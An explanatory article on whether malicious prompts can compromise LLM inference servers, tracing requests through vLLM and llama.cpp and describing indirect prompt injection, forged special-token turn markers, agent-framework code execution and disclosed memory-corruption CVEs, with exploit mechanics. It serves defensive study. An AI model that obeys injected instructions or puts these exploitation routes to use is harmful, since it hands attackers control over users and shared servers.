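# Prompt injection and exploitation of inference servers: can a malicious prompt compromise the serving software?

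## How a request passes through an inference server

An inference server (or inference engine) is software that loads a language model, processes requests and returns the model's output. A chatbot's web page relies on such a program to generate its replies. Widely used examples are vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, Ollama and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result, where the user may never see it. A successful injection changes the model's output. For example, a model that summarises e-mail might add a link to a fraudulent site because one of the e-mails contained an instruction to do so. The inference server has still worked as intended, by running the model on the text it received and returning the result.

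Server exploitation is a different outcome, in which the serving program itself does something its developers did not intend, regardless of the model's output. The program may simply stop, but in the worst cases attackers run their own code on the machine, where they may be able to read other users' requests, copy the model or reach other computers on the same network. Can a prompt, which any chatbot user may send, cause this? *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between the two outcomes. It sets aside jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and uses fuzzing (testing a program with many generated inputs) to look for failures in the software that handles valid requests.

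Whether a malicious prompt can compromise the serving software depends on which programs process the user's data between the request's arrival and the reply, and on what they do with it.

### The route of one request

Suppose a user uploads a photo of the Golden Gate Bridge to a chat application and asks about the weather there. The application forwards the question to the inference server with a tool definition, which describes a function that the model may ask the application to run. The function here, `get_weather`, takes a location and a temperature unit, and comes from an example in vLLM's *Tool Calling*. vLLM and llama.cpp accept the same kind of request because both servers follow OpenAI's API format.

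vLLM's *Architecture Overview* and llama.cpp's *llama-server Development Documentation* assign most steps of the route to a particular process or thread. A process is a running program with its own memory. A thread is a line of execution inside a process, and it shares that memory with the process's other threads.

| Step | What happens to the data | vLLM: process and language | llama.cpp: thread (all in one C++ process) |
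|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP parsing | Bytes become named fields | API server; Python | HTTP thread |
| Media decoding | A compressed file becomes an array of pixel values | API server; Python calling C and C++ | HTTP thread |
| Chat template | Messages and tool definitions become one string | API server; Python | HTTP thread |
| Tokenization | The string becomes integers | API server; Python, usually calling Rust | HTTP thread |
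| Scheduling and batching | The integers get a place in a batch and in memory | Engine core; Python | Inference thread |
| GPU computation | Integers become arrays of numbers | GPU worker; Python launching GPU code | Inference thread, launching GPU code |
| Sampling | An array of scores becomes one integer | GPU worker; Python launching GPU code | Inference thread |
| Detokenization | Integers become text | API server; Python, usually calling Rust | Inference thread |
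| Tool-call parsing | Text becomes a structured request | API server; Python | HTTP thread |

The request arrives as bytes over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Its body is in JSON, a text format for nested fields, and contains the question, the tool definition, the photo, and settings such as the maximum reply length. According to NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal*, a guide to running vLLM under the company's Dynamo software, the client can supply an image as a web address, from which the server fetches the file, or include the file in the request in base64, which represents arbitrary bytes with ordinary characters. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through two Python packages: Uvicorn, a web server, and FastAPI, which connects each web address to the function that handles it. llama.cpp uses a C++ library for HTTP, and its developers ask contributors to convert JSON into native C++ types as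 early as possible.

Next the server decodes the photo. A JPEG file begins with fields that give the picture's width and height, and the decoder uses them to reserve memory for the pixels. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with three colour values each needs room for three million numbers, though the file may be a tenth of that size. Whoever made the file controls all of these figures. vLLM's examples open the image with PIL, a Python library with decoders in C. For video, the release notes of vLLM *v0.29.0* list OpenCV and Torchcodec as options, and both rely on compiled C and C++ code. llama.cpp decodes images with a small C library. Even a server written mostly in Python therefore passes an untrusted file to code in a lower-level language at this step.

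A language model takes one continuous sequence, so the server joins the messages using a chat template, a short script that normally comes with the model. In vLLM, the template is written in Jinja, a template language for Python. It inserts special tokens, which are reserved for marking structure, such as the start of a speaker's turn or the place of an image. It also copies the tool definition into the prompt, so the model receives the description of `get_weather` as more text. vLLM does this by default even when the client has switched tool calls off, unless the operator sets an option to leave the definitions out.

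Tokenization turns the resulting string into tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A common word may be a single token, while a rare one may need several. The template has marked the photo's place with a single placeholder token, but the model will receive many arrays of numbers, called features, computed from the pixels. According to vLLM's *Multi-Modal Data Processing*, the software replaces the placeholder with one copy per feature, or 576 copies for LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images. The server later puts the features into those positions, so the number of placeholders must match the number of features.

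A client can sometimes skip tokenization. Gordic notes that vLLM's input code labels each prompt as text, tokens or embeddings. A prompt embedding is an array of numbers sent in place of text. Ordinary text reaches the later stages only as token numbers chosen by the server's tokenizer, but an embedding contains whatever numbers the client chose.

If the text of the example comes to 224 tokens, the whole prompt is a list of 800 integers. In vLLM, the API server packs this list, the settings and the image data into a message and sends it to the engine core through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. The engine core puts the request into a waiting queue. At every step, it selects the requests that the GPU will process together (batching). It also assigns each request space in the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the server doesn't have to reprocess text. According to Gordic, a cache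 block holds 16 tokens by default, so 800 tokens take up 50 blocks. Requests may share these blocks. If two prompts begin with the same long instructions, vLLM recognises the repeated blocks by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from their tokens, and reuses the stored results.

When the client requires a particular tool, vLLM also uses the tool definition to constrain the model's output, so that the arguments are guaranteed to fit. This method, called structured outputs, rules out every token that would break the required format. The server first compiles the format into a grammar. Gordic places this work in the engine core and notes that third-party libraries such as xgrammar do most of it. The client's definition is therefore both text for the model and input for a compiler inside the server.

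The engine core then passes the batch to the GPU workers. Each worker runs Python code that launches kernels, which are GPU programs typically written in CUDA C++ or Triton, a Python-like language for GPU code. The first kernels use every token number as a position in a large table, so token 15,043 selects row 15,043, and the numbers in that row go into the calculation. According to Gordic, vLLM joins all the requests in a batch into one long sequence and keeps them apart with position numbers and masks, so separating one user's data from another's inside the GPU depends on arithmetic on positions.

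A malicious sentence does not by itself endanger the server, because at this stage "Ignore your previous instructions" goes through the same kinds of multiplication as a recipe does, and no part of the calculation treats the words as commands to the computer. But users control some numbers that the program treats as positions and sizes, including prompt length, image dimensions and, in some interfaces, token numbers. One fix in *v0.29.0* adds a check that the stop tokens a client lists, which end the reply, exist in the model's vocabulary.

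The calculation ends with a score for each token in the vocabulary. Sampling picks one token according to settings such as the temperature, which controls how often the server picks a less likely token. Detokenization converts the token's number back into text. The cycle repeats until the reply reaches its maximum length, the model produces a token that marks the end, or a stop string chosen by the client appears.

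The model's reply to the weather question might be a line that looks like a function call with "San Francisco" as its argument. A tool-call parser, which is part of the server code, finds this line in the model's output, extracts the function name and arguments, and turns them into a structured request to use a tool. Model families write these calls in different formats, such as JSON, text between tags or a Python list, so vLLM offers more than twenty parsers. In automatic mode, unless the client asks for strict checking, the model generates text without format constraints and the parser searches the raw output, which may be malformed. Anyone who can influence what the model writes, including someone whose web page it has read, can therefore influence the parser's input.

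The server only returns the structured request, and the application that sent the original question decides whether to run `get_weather`. A reported prompt injection attack can therefore do serious damage while the inference server works correctly, for example when injected text leads an application to run a destructive command on its own machine.

### Several processes or one

A vLLM server with four GPUs consists of six processes: one API server, one engine core and four GPU workers. A server with eight GPUs, arranged as four copies of the model on two GPUs each, needs 17. vLLM's developers chose this design for speed. When they announced it, they pointed out that a GPU could finish one step of a small model in about five milliseconds. Work such as tokenization and image preparation could then leave the GPU idle unless that work ran at the same time.

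llama.cpp's server normally runs as one process. llama.cpp's documentation gives each HTTP request its own thread, while a single dedicated thread fills the batch, runs the model and samples the next token. The two sides exchange tasks and results through queues in shared memory. An optional router mode places several complete servers behind one address and forwards each request to the one with the right model.

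The difference affects how far damage can spread. In llama.cpp, a faulty write by the image decoder could reach anything else in the process, including other users' prompts and the inference thread's data, and a crash in any thread ends the whole server. In vLLM, a faulty write in the API server cannot directly change the engine core's memory, because the operating system keeps their memory separate. This separation helps less against crashes, since the remaining processes cannot answer requests without an engine core. It also does not restrict which files and network connections each process can use, as a sandbox would.

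The programming language also matters, because Python and ordinary Rust check that every array index is in range and report an error if it isn't, while C, C++ and CUDA leave that check to the programmer. vLLM now has an optional second front end in Rust, which vLLM's *Rust Frontend (experimental)* describes as a replacement for the Python serving layer; the engine still runs in a Python process. Neither Python nor Rust protects the compiled libraries and GPU kernels that it calls. In llama.cpp, every step is in C++ or something close to it, so programmers have to get these checks right at every step.

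### From a crash to running code

Memory corruption occurs when a program error changes memory that the program should not have changed. One form is an out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes data outside the area reserved for it. For example, if a C++ server reserves room for 576 image features but copies in however many the request contains without checking the number, a request with 577 features overwrites whatever lies next in memory.

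The effect of the write depends on what it overwrites. If the space was unused, nothing happens. If it held the length of another user's prompt, that user may get a strange answer, or the program may fail some minutes later in unrelated code. If the write runs into memory that does not belong to the process, the operating system ends the process at once. If it replaces the stored address of a function the program is about to call, the program jumps to wherever the new value points. An attacker who can choose that value may be able to achieve remote code execution, which means running code of their choice on someone else's machine over a network.

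Several obstacles lie between the faulty write and that result. The attacker has to control what the program writes, and often exactly where. Here the extra data is an image feature, a number produced by a long calculation on pixels, and steering it to one exact value may be hard, though a client that sends embeddings directly would have an easier time. The attacker also needs a useful address to put there, and modern operating systems load programs at addresses that change from one start to the next, so a second flaw that reveals addresses is often necessary. These systems also block the execution of memory reserved for data, so the attacker has to build the attack from pieces of code already in the program. Skilled attackers have overcome all of these defences in other software. A crash alone, however, shows only that some input put the program in a state where it could not continue.

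Many crashes do not involve memory corruption. Programmers write assertions, which are checks that stop the program when its records contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues found a combination of valid requests that made SGLang fail such a check and stop, which gives an attacker no control over memory. An unhandled error in Python likewise ends a task or a process without overwriting anything.

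Integer overflow is a less obvious way for user input to affect memory. A signed 32-bit integer can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. If a GPU kernel stores a row of 16,384 numbers for each token, the row at position 131,072 starts at index 2,147,483,648, one above the limit. The index wraps around to a negative number, and the kernel reads or writes in the wrong place. *v0.29.0* fixes an overflow of this type that occurred with long inputs in the kernels for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model. The same release fixes a heap overflow, an out-of-bounds write in memory that a program reserves while running. That flaw was in the code for communication between GPUs, which is several steps removed from user input.

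Denial of service means making a server crash, hang or become too slow to use, and it requires far less of an attacker. *v0.29.0* limits the length of the "cache salt", a string clients use to control who may share cached blocks, because long values could use up the scheduler's processor time. It also fixes a bug that could let repeated requests with the same media terminate the engine. Zhao and colleagues describe another type of failure, in which the server keeps running at normal speed but answers one user with results left over from another's request, so monitoring that checks only for crashes would miss it.

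An attacker can execute code without corrupting memory if a program passes user text to an interpreter that runs it as code. This attack requires no knowledge of memory addresses and tends to work every time. For a server written largely in Python, it deserves as much attention as out-of-bounds writes.

Reports of such flaws usually carry a CVE, which is a public identifier for one disclosed software vulnerability, and a severity score from 0 to 10, most often from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Analysts calculate the basic score from a fixed set of judgements, including whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether they need an account, and how badly the flaw could affect secrecy, data integrity and availability. Under version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the network easily crash a server, but do nothing else, scores 7.5. If the analyst judges that the flaw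 could also give full control over the server's data, the score rises to 9.8. Analysts can base that judgement on what memory corruption allows in principle, even if no one has yet done more than crash the server. A separate, optional rating covers whether a working exploit exists, but the published basic score leaves it out.

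## Who could attack the server, and with what input

A flaw's severity depends on who can deliver the input that triggers it. For example, vLLM's *Security Policy* rates remote code execution as critical if an attacker on the network needs no privileges and no user action. The rating normally drops to high if the attacker first needs privileged network access, or if the flaw exists only in advanced deployments. A flaw that only causes denial of service is rated moderate.

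### Five attacker positions

An attacker with direct API access chooses everything in a request, including the messages, tool definitions, media and settings, and can send many requests at chosen times. Zhao and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who has an ordinary account and sends only valid requests.

The settings a client sends with a request can be enough to attack the server. llama.cpp's server lets a client set `n_discard`, the number of tokens to drop when a conversation outgrows the available space. According to *CVE-2026-21869*, an entry in the security company Averlon's database, the server accepted negative values and then wrote outside the memory it had reserved. The flaw could cause a crash or remote code execution, and has a severity score of 9.8. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, a report by the security company Cyera, covers two more flaws in the same server. Both are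 use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. Neither had a fix on June 1, 2026.

Someone typing into a chat website has less control, because the website's own program writes the request and passes on only the user's text and uploads. But more people may be able to send requests directly to the server than its operator intended. vLLM's *Security*, a guide for operators, warns that the server's API key protects only some of its URL paths. Anyone who can reach the port can, without the key, run the model through `/invocations` or stop all generation through `/pause`. llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* is stricter and tells operators not to use llama.cpp's server if they must expose a model to an untrusted network.

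An attacker who writes a document that the model reads controls much less. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues named this attack indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), and pointed out that a single search query could bring an attacker's text into a model's input. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), Zhan, Song and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only the characters of one tool result, and not the system prompt, the user's task, the tool definitions or the server's configuration. Such an attacker cannot send embeddings or a negative `n_discard`, and has little control over when the request arrives.

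An attack can reach the server through the model's output, which the server turns into text and often parses. A malicious prompt may cause the harmful output. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tell the browser's developers to assume that an attacker who controls any part of a model's input controls all of its output. A model could also produce harmful output without a malicious prompt, because of how someone trained it.

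The supplier of a model file can attack the server before any user sends a prompt. *LIMA*, by Sen, Longoria and Liu, examines files in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp and Ollama load. A GGUF file contains counts, dimensions and offsets that the loading code uses to reserve and fill memory, so a malicious file can corrupt memory as it loads. The file may also contain a chat template. *PYSEC-2026-392*, an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, records that such a template could run code in llama-cpp-python, a Python package built on llama.cpp.

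Finally, an attacker on the server's internal network can reach the channels its machines use to communicate. vLLM leaves these channels insecure by default and relies on the operator to isolate them. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, anyone who could send data to one of these channels could remotely execute code.

On a personal computer, other programs could also attack the server. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) considers a network client, a malicious model supplier, and an unprivileged process running under the same user account as the model, such as a browser extension or a code editor plug-in.

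The direct API user and the document's author attack through the prompt, while the file supplier and the intruder on the internal network use other inputs. An attack through the model's output also counts as a prompt attack if a prompt steered that output. The `n_discard` parameter is a borderline case because it is sent in the same request as the prompt, but a web page or e-mail cannot set it.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies vulnerabilities by whether the model has to do something for the attack to work. Of the 116 vulnerabilities selected from open-source AI projects, 41 met this condition. Under this definition, a bug that lets a prompt crash the server before the model runs is an ordinary software flaw. For an operator, it matters both whether a prompt can deliver the attack and whether the attack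 depends on what the model does.

### Why text should be harmless

In a classic attack on a C program, some of the raw bytes that the attacker sends overwrite an address. A language model doesn't receive the prompt as raw bytes, because the tokenizer first turns it into *n* integers, each between 0 and *V* − 1, where *V* is the vocabulary size. The server then looks up each integer in the model's embedding table, which has *d* numbers in each row, to get an *n* × *d* array. The model's developers fixed *V*, *d* and every number in the table, so the attacker influences only *n* and which rows go into the array.

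The program also sets the shapes of all later arrays from *n* and the model's configuration. The meaning of the words hardly changes the sequence of instructions. The main exception is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, so the text affects how much work each one gets. The sub-networks all do the same kind of arithmetic, though.

An attacker who can only choose words would also struggle to exploit an out-of-bounds write in a GPU kernel, because the kernel writes numbers it has computed rather than bytes the attacker chose.

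The Chromium project accepts a version of this argument. It requires developers to either sandbox a model or convert complex formats into safe ones before the data reaches the process that runs the model. It exempts models that only tokenize a string and then perform inference, because it does not regard this as complex processing. It still recommends a tight sandbox for models that receive untrusted input.

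The argument is sound for ordinary words passing through the model's arithmetic, but an inference server does much more than perform this arithmetic.

### Where the argument fails

Input length is the simplest exception, because the attacker chooses *n*. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes an attack on vLLM v0.11.2 in its default configuration, where all customers share one pool of memory for the KV cache, requests enter strictly in order of arrival and no customer has a quota. An attacker with only ordinary API access can fill the pool and slow down everyone else by sending several very long prompts at once, regardless of the words in them. Per-customer quotas, fairer queuing and strict length limits all weaken the attack. The author of a single web page would have difficulty carrying it out, because it requires coordinating many requests.

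Not every integer is merely data for the model, because some represent special tokens, which ordinary text can often spell. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested 256 of the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub, those whose tokenizers loaded and had a chat template with reserved tokens. With all 256, an ordinary user message could contain a string that the tokenizer converted into a reserved token. The usual remedy is the `split_special_tokens` option, which encodes such strings as plain text. With the option on, 56.6% of the tokenizers still converted at least one string, because the option covers only tokens that the model's publisher has labelled as special. The tokens still converted were most often markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning.

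The tokenizer never produces a number outside the vocabulary, but other parts of the server can. *CVE-2026-54234*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), affects vLLM before version 0.24.0 when it uses speculative decoding, in which a quick drafting step proposes tokens for the main model to check. Certain combinations of valid requests caused the server to select token number *V*, one past the last entry in the vocabulary. The server then changed the number to −1 and used it as input, and a check on the GPU stopped the worker.

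Non-text inputs let an attacker control sizes and shapes that, according to the argument, only the program controls. A client can send vLLM an embedding in sparse form, which lists only the non-zero numbers and declares the full shape separately. A payload of a few hundred bytes can therefore expand to hundreds of gigabytes, so vLLM now checks the declared size against a limit (2 GiB by default) before it reserves the memory. vLLM also rejects audio recordings longer than ten minutes, but an attacker can make a 90-minute recording appear to last nine minutes by putting ten times the true sample rate in its header. vLLM blocks this with a separate limit on decoded bytes.

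When users share state on a server, one user's valid input can affect another user. vLLM starts replying sooner when it can reuse cached results for the beginning of a prompt, so a client can time replies to test guesses about how another user's prompt begins. The vLLM guide cites research in which eight tokens were enough for a nearly perfect signal. Clients can also assign their own identifier to an image so that the server doesn't have to process it again. If two clients use the same identifier for different images, both receive answers about whichever image arrived first. Both problems break the separation between users, though neither corrupts memory or runs code.

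The last exception is output that the server parses again. Tokenization no longer protects the server once it has turned the model's tokens back into characters, so a tool-call parser needs the same care as any other program that reads input from the internet. Chromium therefore requires developers to parse model output in a sandboxed process or restrict it to safe types such as an array of numbers.

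### One web page, four attacks

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a museum opens on Sundays. The assistant fetches the museum's web page, to which an attacker has added text. The assistant's application runs on one machine and the inference server on another. The page could have four different effects, depending on the added text and the flaws in each program.

| Effect of the page | Machine hit | Must the model comply? | Main defence |
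|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives a false answer | None, though the user is misinformed | Yes | Train the model to ignore instructions in data; mark fetched text as data |
| An agent runs a command | The machine or sandbox where the agent's tools run | Yes | Limit the tools, check their arguments, isolate their environment |
| The model writes text that the server's parser mishandles | The inference server | Yes, by writing the text | Make the parser treat output only as data; sandbox the server |
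| The page's text breaks the server during input processing | The inference server | No | Encode marker strings as plain text; check placeholders against the supplied media |

The page might tell the model to give a false answer, such as that the museum has closed, and to recommend a fraudulent ticket site. The attacker can strengthen this by forging the reserved tokens that end the tool result and open a system message, so that the instruction appears to come from the operator. To measure how much the reserved tokens themselves contribute, Zhan and colleagues gave models two versions of each injection with identical characters. One encoded the forged markers as reserved tokens and the other as ordinary tokens. Both had the same number of tokens, since extra tokens might have changed the model's behaviour. An attack succeeded if the agent called the tool the attacker wanted. Ordinary encoding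 lowered the success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points in three model families, but by only 8 points for Qwen3-8B, which treated the forged turn as real because of its wording.

Yang and colleagues found that the benefit of removing reserved tokens also depends on the rest of the prompt. When the system message contained only the task, a forged user turn succeeded in 99.9% of attempts with reserved tokens and in 92.8% without them, when the text only resembled a turn boundary. When the system message also told the model to treat the user's message as data, a plain injection worked on Llama-3.1-8B 4.1% of the time and a forged turn 98.3%. Removing the reserved tokens cut the forged turn's success rate to 50.0%. The tokenizer can therefore weaken an injection considerably without preventing it. In one test with forged system messages, removing the reserved tokens made the attack more successful.

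A prompt can cause a command to run in an agent's tool environment. An agent is an application that lets a model choose tools and supply their arguments, and many developers build agents with a framework, a library that connects the model to those tools. Most well-known cases of a prompt leading to code execution involve such frameworks. The framework, or a tool it calls, runs the model's output as code or uses it in some other privileged operation.

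In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied applications that answered questions by having a model write code. A framework such as LangChain put the user's question into a prompt template, sent it to a model such as GPT-3.5 and executed the code that came back, so anyone who could steer the model could choose the code. The researchers traced paths in the frameworks' source code from functions that accept user input to functions that execute code. They found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, all but one of them remote code execution. They then tried prompts on 51 applications that seemed to be affected and successfully attacked 17. The code ran on the application's server, even though the model might be running at another company.

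Microsoft (2026) described a more recent case in Semantic Kernel, its open-source agent framework. Its researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with "Paris" as the city. By default, the framework inserted the city into a line of Python that filtered the hotel records, then ran that line with `eval`, a function that executes text as code. A malicious prompt could make the model supply a "city" that ended the intended expression early and continued with the attacker's code.

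Before running the line, the framework's validator rejected code that contained any name on a list of dangerous names, and the framework removed Python's built-in functions from the environment. The researchers got around these checks by using names missing from the list. A single prompt opened the calculator program on the machine that ran the agent. Exploiting the vulnerability, CVE-2026-26030, required a way to influence the agent's input and a search tool that used the framework's in-memory store with the default filter. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixed it, mainly by replacing the list of forbidden names with lists of permitted operations and functions.

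A second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, let an injected prompt write files to the agent's machine. Semantic Kernel could run model-written code in a cloud sandbox, and a helper function on the agent's machine copied files out of it. In the .NET version, the developers had accidentally exposed this helper to the model as a tool, and it accepted any destination on that machine. An injected prompt could have the agent write a script in the sandbox and copy it into the Windows Startup folder, where it would run the next time the user signed in. The fix removed the helper from the model's list of tools and restricted where developers' own code could save files.

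In both cases the inference server worked correctly, and the damage occurred in the framework that trusted the arguments. Microsoft concluded that "your LLM is not a security boundary" and that developers should treat every argument the model can influence as attacker input. The pattern is similar in the larger sample from Ma and colleagues, where 34 of the 41 vulnerabilities that required the model's action involved generated code, generated database queries or agents' use of tools. Only three involved the parsing or routing of model output, the category that includes flaws in an inference server's tool-call parser.

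Sometimes, however, an attacker can reach the inference server through the tool environment. In a later post, Microsoft warned about agents that both browse untrusted pages and communicate with privileged services on their own computer. An inference server on a personal computer may be one of those services. vLLM also offers an optional demonstration tool that runs model-written Python in a Docker container, which has no network isolation by default. A web page could induce the model to write code that contacts vLLM's unprotected internal channels from the container, which could give the page's author the same access as someone on the internal network.

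**The parser may mishandle the output.** The museum page gets the model to write a tool call with unusual contents, and the server code that reads it has a bug. For instance, one of vLLM's parsers once evaluated tool arguments as Python code (CVE-2025-9141). The attacker needs no dangerous tool, because the damage occurs before the application receives the call. The machine is also a more valuable target, since the process that parses the reply may be handling many other users' requests. Training the model to resist injections makes the attack harder, but one failure is enough, so the parser should handle any string safely.

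The page could instead contain text that can crash the server, such as a string that spells the placeholder for an image or video when no such file is supplied. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) describes this flaw in vLLM from version 0.6.1 until the fix in 0.20.0. The tokenizer turned the string into reserved tokens, and the server then looked up the dimensions of media that did not exist. The lookup raised an ordinary unhandled Python error, which could end the worker process. The flaw has a severity score of 6.5 and does not affect secrecy or data integrity. Ding and Xu (2025), in *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens*, crashed vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and Ollama with text-only requests of this type.

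Ding and Xu placed the strings directly in a user's message. Placing them in a web page should also work if the application passes on the page's text unchanged, since Zhan and colleagues report that vLLM also converts marker strings inside tool results. The attack doesn't depend on the model following instructions, because the model never produces a response, and a filter that searches for malicious instructions may find none. To address the cause, Yang and colleagues propose a tokenizer that lets the chat template insert reserved tokens directly but encodes messages and documents with a separate encoder that cannot produce them.

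Companies have disagreed over whether such crashes are security flaws. According to Ding and Xu, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft fixed the problem in their products, while Meta classed it as self-inflicted denial of service. Meta's description covers a user who breaks only their own session, so it does not fit the museum example, in which the attacker wrote the page, an unsuspecting visitor's question brought it to the server, and everyone else on that server could lose service.

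## Reported flaws triggered by embeddings, media and text

The placeholder crash in vLLM ended a worker process without corrupting its memory. Three other disclosed flaws did involve memory corruption, each triggered by data in a request: a prompt embedding in CVE-2025-62164, a video in CVE-2026-22778 and the text of the prompt in CVE-2025-52566. All chat users can type text and some can submit a video, but most cannot send an embedding.

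### CVE-2025-62164: an embedding that writes outside its array

A prompt embedding is an array with one row of numbers per token, and the model determines the length of each row. The client saves this array as a file in the format of PyTorch, the library vLLM uses for its calculations, then encodes the file in base64 and puts it in the request. According to OSV's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025), vLLM opened the file with `torch.load` and then checked that it contained an array in one of three number formats.

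vLLM's developers had guarded against the best-known danger of such files. PyTorch's format builds on pickle, a Python format whose files can contain instructions that run during loading. vLLM used the option `weights_only`, which accepts only arrays and other simple data. But a file without any instructions can still describe an impossible array.

The problem arose with embeddings in sparse form. In a toy model with four numbers per token, the full form of an embedding for two tokens has eight cells, numbered 0 to 7. The sparse form declares the shape (2 × 4) and lists each non-zero value with its row and column, both counted from zero. To expand it, the program reserves eight cells, fills them with zeros and writes each value to the cell numbered row × 4 + column.

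| Position in the file | Cell | Where the value lands |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 2 | 1 × 4 + 2 = 6 | Inside the array |
| Row 3, column 1 | 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 | Six cells past the last one |
| Row −1, column 0 | −1 × 4 + 0 = −4 | Four cells before the first one |

PyTorch can check every position against the declared shape, but by default it skips this check to save time. The original advisory dates this default to PyTorch 2.8.0, while a later one, OSV's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (2026), dates it to about version 2.0. vLLM 0.10.2 and 0.11.0 expanded clients' arrays with `to_dense` without turning the check on, so a file with a position outside the declared shape caused an out-of-bounds write in the server's memory.

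With this type of write, the attacker's file specifies both the location and the value, whereas an ordinary overflow runs past the end of a buffer and overwrites everything in its path. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164* lists this weakness as a "write-what-where condition". Positions are counted from the start of the array, so an attacker could target nearby data without knowing any address. To make the program run other code, they would normally still need to learn where that code was.

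According to the advisory, the flaw directly causes a crash and might also allow code execution. Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of the AXION Security Research Team found the flaw, and vLLM's developers published it in November 2025 with a severity score of 8.8. The score is based on an attacker who has an ordinary account.

In the affected versions, vLLM servers were probably exposed even if the operator had not set `--enable-prompt-embeds`, the documented option for enabling prompt embeddings. The loading code printed in the original advisory does not check for the option, and the advisory describes every user with API access as a possible attacker. According to the advisory of January 2026, the first fix, in version 0.11.1, only disabled the feature by default, which would have changed nothing if the feature had already been off.

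That first fix also left the unchecked write in place for operators who used embeddings. The remaining flaw has its own identifier, and NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) gives 0.13.0 as the first version without the flaw. The record also lists Red Hat's AI Inference Server, a commercial product, as affected.

The repair relied on a PyTorch check that is a single setting for the whole process. For each embedding, vLLM saved the current setting, turned the check on, loaded the array and then restored the old setting. vLLM's chat interface later began to accept several embeddings in one request, and the server loaded them at the same time. The first load could then restore the setting to "off" before the second had expanded its array, leaving that array unchecked. OSV's *vLLM* entry for this flaw, CVE-2026-73557, covers versions from 0.20.2rc0 until the fix in 0.26.0. The flaw affects only servers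 with embeddings enabled, and its score of 6.3 reflects only a limited loss of service.

vLLM's current documentation still warns that an embedding of the wrong shape may crash the engine, and it advises operators to enable the feature only for trusted users. No wording of a text prompt could have triggered the out-of-bounds write, because text never passes through `torch.load`. The author of a web page could not have done so either, unless an application turned the page into an embedding file with positions that the author chose. The people who could use this flaw were clients with direct access to the API.

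### CVE-2026-22778: a video link that runs code

An attacker could run commands on a vLLM server by sending it a link to a video. OSV's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* (2026) lists versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1 as affected and gives the flaw a score of 9.8. The server had to be running a model that accepts video, but it needed no other unusual setting because vLLM fetched the file and decoded it with OpenCV by default. OpenCV contained its own copy of FFmpeg, a widely used collection of media decoders written mostly in C.

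The attack combined two weaknesses. The first was an out-of-bounds write in the decoder for JPEG2000, an image format that can be used for video frames. Many video formats store brightness separately from colour. Because the eye notices less detail in colour, each colour plane often has half the width and height of the brightness plane. At one byte per value, a frame of 150 by 64 pixels then needs 9,600 bytes for brightness but only 2,400 (75 × 32) for each colour plane.

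A JPEG2000 file also contains a field that assigns its channels to planes. FFmpeg's decoder followed this assignment without checking whether the sizes matched. A malicious file could therefore direct the brightness values into the space reserved for a colour plane, where 7,200 of the 9,600 bytes would not fit. For a frame of width *W* and height *H*, the excess is

*WH* − (*W*/2)(*H*/2) = 0.75 *WH* bytes,

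so the attacker chooses its size by choosing the frame's dimensions. A frame of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would write 750,000 bytes past the end.

The attacker also has considerable control over what the decoder writes, because the excess bytes are the picture's brightness values. The attacker could use them to overwrite a function address stored next to the colour plane, making the program jump to an address taken from the picture.

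The overflow alone would usually only cause a crash, because the operating system randomises memory addresses. The second weakness leaked an address to the client. When a client sent an invalid image, PIL's error message included the memory address of the object holding the file, and vLLM returned that message. The address was at a fairly predictable distance from the standard C library, which contains functions for running commands. According to the advisory, the leak reduced the library's possible locations from about four billion to about eight.

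The leak corrupts nothing by itself, but it is the weakness NVD records in *CVE-2026-22778*, which classifies the flaw as sensitive information in a log file. That classification does not reveal that the advisory describes a complete route to command execution, or that the route depends on a decoder two layers below vLLM's own code.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical, the company's highest level, because an attacker needed neither an account nor any action by a user. A default vLLM installation requires no credentials. Setting an API key did not block the attack, because the unprotected `/invocations` path accepted the same videos.

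vLLM's developers addressed both weaknesses. According to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*, they removed addresses from error messages and moved to a version of OpenCV with a repaired decoder. Either change breaks the published attack, but only the new decoder stops the memory corruption. The security company advised operators who could not update to disable their video model.

The server decodes the video before the model runs, so the model plays no part in this attack. A user of a chat application could have carried it out if the application accepted video links and forwarded them unchanged. An attacker who put the link in the text of a web page would normally fail, because the link reaches the server only as text and nothing downloads the file.

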